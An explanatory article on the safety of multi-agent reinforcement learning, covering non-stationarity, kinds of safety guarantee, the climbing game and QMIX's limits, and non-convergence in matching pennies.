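# Safety of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

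## What changes when several agents learn at once

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent can be a robot, a car, a pricing program or a language model with tools. Testing each agent alone does not show whether the group is safe, because the result of an agent's action depends on what the others do at the same moment, and the others keep changing their behavior as they learn.

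### One robot, then two

A warehouse robot carries bins from the shelves to a packing station. At each step it observes the state (where it is and whether it holds a bin), takes an action (drive one square, pick up or wait) and receives a reward of 1 for delivering a bin and 0 otherwise. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, with later rewards discounted so that they count for less. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a delivery ten steps away counts for about 0.60 and one twenty steps away for about 0.36. If the robot can reach the station in ten steps by a narrow aisle or in twenty by a loop around the shelving, it should learn to take the aisle.

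The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A classic algorithm for it, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ per state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows. After every step it nudges one entry towards what just happened:

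$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and a robot that tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires the laws governing rewards and transitions to stay the same throughout, which is easy to overlook when there is only one robot in the building.

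With a second robot, the model becomes a Markov game, in which all agents act at each step and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. With ten actions per agent, $N$ agents have $10^N$ joint actions, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. Each robot's long-run reward depends on the joint policy, which consists of all the agents' policies, so the best policy for robot 1 depends on robot 2's policy.

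The usual substitute for "best" is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a Markov game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards always has one, though it may have several. Suppose both robots face the same choice between aisle and loop, from opposite ends, and the aisle is one robot wide. Robot 1 taking the aisle and robot 2 taking the loop is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't favor either one, and it includes no safety requirement.

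### Why each agent's problem keeps moving

Robot 1 chooses its own action $a_i$ but not the actions of the others, which the notation bundles together as $a_{-i}$. Write $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)$ for the probability that the others choose $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. To get the transition rule that robot 1 actually faces, average the full rule over what the others might do:

$$P_i(s'|s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\, P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

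The $P$ on the right is the physics of the warehouse, which does not change. The factor $\pi_{-i}$ is the other agents' policies, so it changes every time they update, and $P_i$ changes with it. This change in one agent's learning problem, caused by the other agents also learning, is called non-stationarity. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding equation for Q-values and identifies the same factor as the part that changes.

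In the warehouse, suppose robot 2 enters the aisle from the far end with probability $q$, and two robots in the aisle jam and deliver nothing. If robot 1 enters, the probability of a jam is then $q$, so entering is worth about $0.60 \times (1-q)$, against 0.36 for the loop. The aisle is better at $q = 0.1$ (0.54) and worse at $q = 0.8$ (0.12), and the switch comes at about $q = 0.4$. Robot 1's best choice therefore depends on robot 2's policy, even though the warehouse stays the same. Robot 1's expected return can also fall while its own policy is unchanged. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this point formally.

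*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives a modern version of the convergence proof, one step of which fails when another agent is learning. The proof tracks how often action $a$ in state $s$ has led to $s'$ with a running average, $Y \leftarrow (1-\alpha)Y + \alpha X$, where $X$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ happened and 0 otherwise. It then applies a classic theorem of Robbins and Monro to show that $Y$ converges to the true frequency. The theorem requires $X$ to have the same mean on every visit, but that mean is $P_i(s'|s,a_i)$ at the time of the visit, which drifts as robot 2 learns.

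Suppose robot 1 enters the aisle 1,000 times while $q = 0.1$, then robot 2 changes its habits and $q$ rises to 0.8. Let $\alpha = 1/n$ on the $n$th visit, which meets the theorem's conditions and makes $Y$ a plain average. After 500 more entries, robot 1 estimates the jam rate at 0.33. Because this is still below 0.4, it keeps entering the aisle, although four in five entries now end in a jam. A constant learning rate would reduce the weight of old data sooner, but it violates the condition that learning rates shrink, so the proof doesn't apply in either case.

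Learning can still succeed without the proof. If robot 2 stops learning, its behavior becomes a fixed part of robot 1's environment, and robot 1 is back in an ordinary Markov decision process, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. But whether robot 2 ever settles depends partly on robot 1. Some pairs of learners settle, while others keep changing in response to each other indefinitely, as in the textbook case of matching pennies.

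### Learning apart and learning together

The simplest response is to ignore the problem and use independent learners, each of which runs a single-agent algorithm such as Q-learning and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues report that such learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, yet often do well enough in practice. Foerster and colleagues agree, but warn of a problem with deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network on stored past experience. When the other agents have since changed, much of that experience describes an environment that no longer exists. One of their fixes is to store how likely the other agents were to choose their actions at the time, and to give an old experience less weight if they would now be unlikely to act that way.

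At the other extreme, one controller could choose every agent's action. This makes the team a single learner again, but the controller has to search the $10^N$ joint actions and stay in constant contact with every robot.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the most common of the three approaches to training cooperative teams. It falls between fully centralised and fully decentralised learning. The agents train with information about everyone, usually in a simulator, and then each acts on its own observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the idea "quite vague", since the extra information can be almost anything, including the other agents' policies, shared network parameters or a joint estimate of value.

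A typical design has a "critic", a network that scores joint actions during training. Because the critic's input includes everyone's actions, it faces the full transition rule $P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$, which does not change as the agents learn. The value of a joint action still shifts, though, because it also depends on how the agents behave afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that once training ends, the designers remove the critic or the agents ignore it. This is a drawback for safety, because a robot that learned to avoid collisions with the help of a critic that took in both robots' positions must then avoid them with only its own sensors. Zhang and colleagues observe that the method also helps less when the agents have different goals, because no single score then serves them all.

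Training agents together doesn't solve credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward or cost. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents collect items on a grid, and the team earns 1 for each item. Agent A mistakenly moves away from an item it sees. In the same step, agent B picks up a different item, the team earns 1, and A's learning algorithm reinforces the mistake. COMA, an algorithm with a central critic, addresses this with a counterfactual comparison. It takes the critic's score for the team's actions and subtracts the average score over the actions A might have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. This largely removes the effect of B's item from A's learning signal. Shared costs also need to be attributed to individual agents. If a robot drives into one that is standing still and both receive the same penalty,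 the stationary robot's behavior is discouraged as much as the other's, and it probably learns the wrong thing.

### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents share objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as when two robots that earn the same reward for total deliveries jam the aisle. Conflict is failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. The term is broader here than in everyday use and covers any outcome where some agent could have done better without another doing worse. Two delivery firms whose robots crowd a shared charging station until nobody can charge are in conflict, even if the robots never touch. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when sellers who ought to compete keep prices high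 at their customers' expense.

To study miscoordination, the same team fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models, even though each specialised model was following a good rule. Neither model was learning during the test, so the experiment shows the effect of incompatible conventions but not of moving targets.

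Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they think more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because the harm there comes from agents pursuing their own objectives well. For the same reason, they argue that alignment, in the sense of making each AI system act on the wishes of the person or firm it serves, is not enough for safety, since two faithful agents can serve people whose interests clash. They acknowledge that these three categories don't cover every failure, because some groups fail when an agent is incompetent or open to attack, whatever the objectives are.

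### Two cars at a junction

Two cars meet at an unprotected junction, where no traffic light holds back oncoming cars while another car turns. Car A is about to turn across the path of car B, which is going straight. Each can wait or go. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each pair.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A goes** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

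Suppose two makers each train a self-driving car among drivers who always give way. Both cars learn to go, and both pass every test. The first time they meet, they crash because both go. Going is safe for either car when the other gives way, so whether an action is safe depends on what the other car does.

Separate lists of permitted actions for each car can therefore make the junction safe only if they also exclude a safe combination. Three of the four combinations are safe, all except the one in which both cars go. But if A's list contains "go", B's must contain only "wait", which also rules out the safe case where A waits and B goes. A priority rule ("the turning car yields") removes "go" from one car's list in advance whenever the other car is there. Alternatively, the cars can communicate, or each can observe the other before it commits.

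An equilibrium doesn't rule out crashes either. "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes" are both Nash equilibria, and both are safe. In a third equilibrium, each car goes at random with probability 1/101. The other car's expected payoff is then 0 whether it goes or waits, so neither car can gain by changing its strategy alone. Both cars go, and crash, in one of every 10,201 meetings on average. A proof that a learning process converges to a Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that the cars will avoid crashing.

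### Four things called a guarantee

Papers in this field offer guarantees of at least four kinds, and the word alone does not reveal which.

The oldest kind of guarantee is convergence of learning, which means that the policies, or the estimates behind them, eventually stop changing. It doesn't specify where they stop, as the random drivers at the junction show, or what happens during learning. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state forever, which in a real warehouse includes driving into the shelves. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether agents should aim for a Nash equilibrium at all, since the case for it assumes agents that can reason perfectly about one another.

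Then there is the expected-cost guarantee, a proof that average cost stays within a budget. It adds to the model a cost $c$ for unsafe outcomes and asks for the policy that earns the most reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the budget. With several agents the model is a constrained Markov game, the setting of team algorithms such as MACPO. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe this as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, largely because the mathematics is well developed. But it permits individual violations. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is one crash per 5,000 meetings, the random drivers comply with room to spare. They note, too, that the best policy under such a limit may have to be random, mixing actions so as to land exactly on the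 budget. An average also hides how the harm is spread. A hundred runs with a light scrape in each can cost the same as ninety-nine clean runs and a wreck.

A limit on the probability of violation is closer to what most people mean by risk. It requires that the chance of a run ever reaching an unsafe state be at most $\delta$. If $c$ is 1 for each unsafe step and there is no discounting, an expected-cost budget of $\delta$ guarantees this, because the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never less than the probability of at least one. Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee that the expected cost stays within $\delta$, because one bad run can contain many unsafe steps, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the two formulations are not equivalent. Discounting weakens the relationship further. With $\gamma = 0.99$,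 a crash at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the cost of a run, instead of 1.

The probability limit $\delta$ doesn't restrict how severe a violation can be, and small risks for each pair of agents can add up across a fleet. Twenty robots make 190 pairs, so if each pair has at most a 0.1% chance of colliding during a shift, we can conclude only that the chance of any collision in the fleet is at most 19%. If $\delta$ was calculated with the other agents' policies held fixed, it no longer applies once those agents update.

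The strictest kind is the every-step guarantee, a proof that the system never reaches an unsafe state under stated assumptions. For a car, this might mean always keeping at least a set distance from every other car. Kushwaha and colleagues consider such constraints much harder to meet than limits on a total, since a single unlucky step breaks them, and say that designers often enforce them with a separate component that overrides the learned policy. The guarantee is more demanding if it must also hold at every step of training, which is the case *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a guarantee that sounds similar but is weaker, in which total cost stays within a limit with probability 1. Every run then stays within its budget, but it may include unsafe steps until the budget is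 spent.

A guarantee of safety at every step holds only if its stated assumptions do. These usually concern sensor accuracy, braking force and, with several agents, what the other agents might do. A proof that car A never hits a car that brakes normally doesn't apply to one that fails to brake. Safety at every step also doesn't ensure that the agents finish their tasks, since two cars that wait at a junction forever are safe at every step but never cross.

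## Two cooperating learners in the climbing game

Two agents that share a reward can still settle on a joint action that gives them less than another available one, even though their interests don't conflict. The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Agents A and B each choose one of three actions simultaneously, without communicating, and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions. They repeat the game thousands of times.

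| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B plays b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B plays b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

### Why the agents miss the 11

At the start neither agent has learned anything, so each faces a partner that chooses more or less at random. Against such a partner, B averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 with b0, −5.67 with b1 and 1.67 with b2, so b0 looks worst even though B needs it to get the 11. A's averages, taken down the columns, are −6.33 for a0, −7.67 for a1 and 3.67 for a2. Both agents therefore come to favor their third actions, a2 and b2, which together give a reward of 5.

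From there the payoff climbs in two steps. While A plays a2, B does better with b1, which raises the payoff to 6. Once B plays b1, A does better with a1, which raises it to 7. The climb stops there because if either agent tries its first action alone, the payoff drops to −30. Both the 7 and the 11 are Nash equilibria, and the agents would have to switch in the same round to get from one to the other without a loss. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed at 7.

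This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's action in the worse one does better against arbitrary actions by the others. The paper adds that this requires at least three actions per agent. In the climbing game without a2 and b2, the first action would average −9.5 against a random partner and the second −11.5, so both agents would favour the first action, which gives 11 when both choose it. With the third action available, they turn to it instead because it never risks the −30.

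*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that in games with a shared payoff the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but that other equilibria can be worse by any amount. It attributes relative overgeneralisation to risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium with the higher expected payoff when neither player is sure which one the other will choose. That doesn't quite fit the climbing game, where the learners end up at the equilibrium that pays 7 even though the one that pays 11 has the higher expected payoff under that uncertainty (−9.5, compared with −11.5).

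### What a larger penalty does

Suppose each −30 stands for a crash, and a designer who wants fewer crashes changes both to −100. The cell that pays 11 involves no crash, so its payoff stays the same. B's average for b0 still drops from −6.33 to −29.67, while its average for b2 stays at 1.67. For b0 to be B's best choice, A has to play a0 at least 61% of the time under the old penalty and 83% under the new one, assuming it splits its remaining choices evenly between a1 and a2.

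Claus and Boutilier measured this effect in a companion game, the penalty game. It has two equilibria worth 10, a penalty $k$ when the agents aim for different ones, and a safe equilibrium worth 2. Over 100 trials for each setting, the learners reached an equilibrium worth 10 less often as $k$ fell from 0 towards −100.

This matters for safety when the best joint action also removes a hazard. For example, two robots might be able to lift a fallen shelf away from a fire exit together, but a robot that lifts alone drops it. A larger penalty for dropping the shelf makes the robots more likely to leave the exit blocked, even though lifting together is as safe as before.

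### Observing the partner's action doesn't help much

An independent learner in this game keeps one value per action. Claus and Boutilier compared it with a joint-action learner, which also observes its partner's actions. The joint-action learner keeps nine values, one for each pair of actions, and counts how often its partner has chosen each action.

The extra knowledge made little difference. In a simple game that paid 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, independent learners coordinated quickly, and joint-action learners did only somewhat better. This is because a joint-action learner rates each of its actions by averaging the possible payoffs, weighted by how often the partner has chosen the action that leads to each one. The result is nearly the same as the plain average an independent learner uses. B can know that a0 and b0 together pay 11 and still rate b0 poorly, because A hardly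 ever plays a0.

Claus and Boutilier proved that play converges to an equilibrium with near certainty for both kinds of learner. Besides the usual conditions for Q-learning, the proof requires exploration to fade over time. The theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium play reaches, and fading exploration also slows every step of the climb. Old counts slow a joint-action learner further, because after B moves to b1, A has to see b1 many times before it stops expecting b2.

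They saw little hope for independent learners but suggested that the others explore optimistically, rating each action by the highest reward it could lead to. This did badly in the penalty game with $k = -10$, because two joint actions gave a reward of 10 and the agents had no way to agree on one. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to choose the matching action, they reached a reward of 10 every time.

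### Hysteretic and lenient learning

Later work found that independent learners can be optimistic too. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, uses a large learning rate $\alpha$ for good surprises and a small one, $\beta$, for bad surprises:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r \ge Q(a) \\ Q(a) + \beta\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r < Q(a) \end{cases}$$

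With $\beta = \alpha$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\beta = 0$ the value only rises, towards the best reward the action has produced. The idea is that an early bad result probably reflects the partner's inexperience more than the action's quality.

If $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$ and A plays at random, B's value for b0 settles where the upward and downward updates balance, $10\,(11 - Q) = (Q + 30) + Q$, which gives 6.67. The same calculation gives 4.76 for b1 and 4.17 for b2. A's values are 6.67, 3.33 and 5.42. Both agents now prefer their first action, so they reach the payoff of 11. How much optimism this takes depends on the penalty. $\alpha$ must be more than 7 times $\beta$ when the penalty is −30, and more than 21 times when it is −100.

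This method fails when rewards are noisy. Suppose the cell that paid 7 now pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is unchanged. A learner with $\beta = 0$ eventually records 14 for it and prefers it to the cell that pays 11. If A keeps playing a1, the hysteretic learner with the tenfold ratio settles at an estimate of about 12.7 for b1, which is also too high, whereas an ordinary averaging learner would estimate 7.

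In lenient learning, the agent updates normally when a reward is at least as good as expected and ignores a worse one with some probability. That probability starts high and falls as the agent gains experience with the action, so the agent tracks the best reward at first and the average reward later. Wei and Luke tested their version against several other algorithms, including hysteretic learning, on games with and without noise, and it was in the top group more often than any other. However, the method assumes that the partner will have improved by the time the agent stops ignoring low rewards.

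None of these learners needs central information, since each uses only its own actions and rewards. But the hysteretic learner's optimism creates a safety risk. Against a random partner, it estimates the value of b0 at 6.67, when the true average is −6.33. If the partner goes on to learn a0, this optimism helps. If the partner stays erratic, as a faulty robot or a distracted person might, B keeps choosing b0, receives −30 in a third of all rounds, and still rates b0 above the safe b2.

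### Why QMIX cannot represent the table

Many teams that train centrally and act separately use value decomposition. Each agent has a network that scores its own actions, and a mixing function combines the scores into a value for the joint action, $Q_{tot}$, which the algorithm trains on the shared reward. This also deals with credit assignment, since each agent gets a score of its own. The simplest method, VDN, adds the scores up. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, provided they are monotonic, meaning that $Q_{tot}$ never falls when an individual score rises:

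$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

Because of this condition, when each agent picks its own top-scoring action, the team gets the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$ without searching every combination.

The climbing game violates the monotonicity condition. If B's network scores b0 at least as high as b1, the b0 row must be at least as high as the b1 row in every column, but in the a1 column b0 has −30 and b1 has 7. If the network instead scores b1 at least as high as b0, the a0 column breaks the condition, because b1 has −30 there and b0 has 11. More training can't fix this. The original paper, *QMIX* (2018), acknowledges that the method cannot exactly represent any case where an agent's best action depends on what the others do in the same step. The junction in the previous section is one of these cases, because going is right only if the other car waits.

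QMIX can misestimate the payoff table and still choose the best joint action. *MAVEN* (2019) points this out, but also proves that for some payoff tables with three or more actions, QMIX learns a suboptimal policy when the agents sample all joint actions equally. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) shows that QMIX estimates the value of the best joint action exactly if it picks that action, but can be far off otherwise. In the paper's example, QMIX estimates a value of −12 for a joint action worth 8.

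A single network that scores every joint action separately has no such restriction, but the large number of joint actions makes it hard to train. In *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), such a network failed to learn a variant of the climbing game in the training time allowed. Of the networks that split the value into parts, only one recovered the value of the best joint action.

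### Deep learning experiments since 2025

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained VDN and QMIX five times each on a table that gives a reward of 8 if both agents choose their first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. With random exploration, QMIX estimated the value of the best cell as −7.76. That is close to −8, the average of the five cells where at least one agent chooses its first action (one 8 and four −12s), so QMIX had in effect averaged those cells.

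Their remedy gives each agent an extra network that learns mainly from better-than-expected returns and is used only to guide exploration. The main network learns as usual but trains on the good joint action more often. With the extra network, QMIX valued the best cell at 7.8. The extra network receives the full environment state, so it needs centralized training. It tracks the highest return, so noisy rewards would presumably distort its estimates too, though the harm should be smaller because it doesn't choose the final actions.

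The same team also tested a predator-prey game, in which each predator observes only a small area around itself. Two predators that attempt a capture together earn 10, and one that tries alone incurs a penalty. VDN learned to hunt when the penalty was −2 and failed when it was −4. QMIX learned to do nothing in both cases and earned zero. At −4, adding noise to QMIX's value estimates or rewarding curiosity didn't help, and only the optimistic exploration got the predators to hunt. This is good evidence that more exploration is not enough if it is undirected.

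*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removed QMIX's monotonic condition. On a similar table, with 12 in the best cell, ordinary QMIX valued that cell at −12 and chose a cell worth 0, while the unrestricted version recovered the 12. The agents mostly chose the action they already rated highest, which probably explains why QMIX's error was larger here. If each agent explores 10% of the time and otherwise avoids its first action, the pair gets −12 about 58 times for every time it gets 12. The unrestricted version also beat QMIX on three StarCraft combat maps and three football tasks, averaged over five runs. It too needs central training.

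Hu and colleagues try to prove that learning escapes from any solution in which the agents' separate choices miss the best joint action. One step assumes that some agent can then improve the payoff by changing only its own action. This is false in their own payoff table, where the agents receive 0 and either one would get −12 by changing its action alone. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

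*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a decentralised alternative that derives optimism from the mathematics of risk. Its agents give extra weight to high returns, and a parameter sets how much. In a small grid world, ordinary learners gathered at a safe but inferior spot, while the optimistic ones went to the best spot, where a partner's misstep brings a penalty of 10. On a harder task, in which two agents balance a ball on a table, the optimistic method did only slightly better than the others. Over ten runs it scored 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for plain Q-learning, which had a standard deviation of 4.1. The update rule also assumes that a joint action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so it has no guarantee where outcomes are random.

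Agents that could read each other's policies would not have to be optimistic. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, language models write each agent's policy as program code and revise it after reading the partner's code. In one run of the climbing game, both agents committed to the action that gives a reward of 11 when both choose it. This method requires every agent to disclose its policy, which is a demanding condition when the agents come from different developers.

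Optimism becomes riskier as teams grow. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which still uses the climbing game as a benchmark, studies the opposite error, in which a team overrates its best option. When value estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate is likely to be too high. The paper proves that for $N$ agents with $|A|$ actions each and errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, this overestimate averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln|A|}$. With three actions each, that limit is $2.1\sigma$ for two agents and $4.7\sigma$ for ten.

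Their method replaces the highest estimate with a weighted average over joint actions in which at most one agent departs from its preferred choice. This raised QMIX's median win rate over five runs on one of the hardest StarCraft maps from 38.3% to 75.6%. But in the climbing game, if one agent departs from the joint action that pays 11, the possible results include both −30s. If a later stage of a task resembles the climbing game, this averaging lowers the value of reaching that stage and may bring back some of the caution that the optimistic methods were meant to remove.

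## Learning that never settles in matching pennies

The learners in the climbing game settled on a joint action, though not the best one, but learners with opposed interests may never settle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability, because the opponent can exploit any preference for one side.

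### Two gradient learners spiral outwards

Let the first player choose heads with probability $1/2+x$ and the second with probability $1/2+y$. The coins match with probability

$$(\tfrac12+x)(\tfrac12+y)+(\tfrac12-x)(\tfrac12-y)=\tfrac12+2xy$$

The first player's expected payoff is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which comes to $4xy$. The second player's is $-4xy$, and the equilibrium is at $x=y=0$.

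Suppose both players learn by policy gradient, the method behind much of modern reinforcement learning. Each works out how fast its own payoff rises as it changes its own probability, and takes a step in that direction. The slope is $4y$ for the first player and $-4x$ for the second. With step size $\eta$ and simultaneous updates,

$$x'=x+4\eta y,\qquad y'=y-4\eta x$$

Squaring and adding gives the new squared distance from the equilibrium, and the terms in $xy$ cancel:

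$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+16\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

So every step takes the players further from the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.05$, the squared distance grows by 4% per step, and the distance itself grows fivefold in about 82 steps. If the first player starts at 60% heads and the second at 50%, that is enough for one of them to reach always or never showing heads. On the way, they circle the equilibrium about once every 32 steps, as the first player tries to match the second and the second tries to avoid a match.

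Probabilities can't pass 0 or 1, so a real learner would cut the step short there, but the pair still wouldn't settle. A step cut short leaves them at least 0.5 from the equilibrium, and any other step increases the distance, so they circle near the edges forever. Smaller steps only delay this (at $\eta=0.005$ the fivefold growth takes about 8,000 steps). A shrinking step size, which the convergence proof for Q-learning relied on, also fails because no step of any size brings the players closer to the equilibrium. Taking turns is a little better. If the second player responds to the first player's new probability, $x^2+y^2+4\eta xy$ stays constant until a player hits an edge, so the pair neither spirals out nor settles.

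### How far the failure generalises

The failure of learning to settle in matching pennies could be specific to that game and one learning rule. Three theorems address whether it occurs more generally, and their assumptions differ considerably.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study "uncoupled" learning rules, in which a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current policies and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly every practical learner is uncoupled. They prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule that runs in continuous time and depends only on the current policies converges in every game of certain families, even though each game in them has exactly one equilibrium. Convergence here means stable convergence, where small disturbances near the equilibrium die out. The theorem doesn't assume that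 the players are trying to improve their payoffs.

One of their examples shows why. Three players sit in a ring, each with two actions, and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. At the equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2. For any probability near 1/2, a slight change to player 3's payoffs would make that probability player 1's equilibrium choice, with the other two still at 1/2, so player 1 would have to stay there. Player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay there in the original game when the other two are at 1/2. The same argument applies to the other two, so no player's rule pulls its own probability back towards 1/2. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. This rules out stable convergence, which needs all of them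 to have negative real parts.

The theorem does not rule out uncoupled rules that work in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where one player's losses are the other's gains. Matching pennies is one of these, so a better rule for it can exist. Randomness and memory also change what uncoupled rules can achieve. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, whenever the game has one. For games with many players and comparatively few actions each, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that a simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. Neither result covers matching pennies, which has no equilibrium of this kind.

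For robots and other physical systems, the closest result concerns linear-quadratic games, in which several controllers act on one system, such as two motors driving the same cart. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the controllers' inputs. Each controller sets its input in proportion to the state and has its own quadratic cost. With a single controller, policy gradient reliably finds the optimum. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, prove that several controllers can fail to converge to the equilibrium even when they start close to it. Their theorem assumes positive definite costs, at least one controller that could stabilise the system, initial states that vary in every direction, and small enough steps. Above all, it assumes that the equilibrium is a saddle point of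 the learning process, which attracts the policies along some directions and repels them along others. Controllers initialised at random near such an equilibrium then have zero probability of converging to it.

Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 two-player games for each of many parameter settings and found such saddle points in between 0 and 25% of the games, depending on the setting. In two of these games, they started the learners near the equilibrium, and both pairs ended up in a repeating cycle. Each player had only two parameters, so the percentages don't carry over to neural networks, but it is hard to see why a larger network would remove the problem. In zero-sum games, by contrast, policy gradient always converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, and *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence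 from further away when one player leads and the other responds.

The most general theorem drops the restriction on what players know about each other. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) consider any learning rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, even one that uses every player's payoffs. They give a game with three actions per player in which no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run behavior. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, which has a hole, while the space of all joint policies has none. The proof uses this difference to show that under any such rule, some starting points must end up somewhere other than the loop.

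That game is a special case because most games have isolated equilibria, and a continuous loop of them requires exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues extend the result to games without ties by using approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than about 0.09 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. But this version requires the rule's long-run behavior to include every approximate equilibrium, so a rule that always reached the same one would count as a failure, even though that would be a good outcome for safety.

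In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier theorem, now suggest that the real obstacle is computation. In any game without ties, a rule that converges is easy to describe. The players pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it, but they must find that equilibrium before they can take the first step, and finding it is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but for which nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if every step of an always-convergent rule were quick to compute, all PPAD problems could be solved in polynomial time. They prove this for the rule above and give related evidence for others, but the general conjecture is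 open.

### What players can achieve on average

A weaker goal is within reach of players who know nothing about each other's payoffs. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, with the others' actions left as they were:

$$R_i(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a,a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\big]$$

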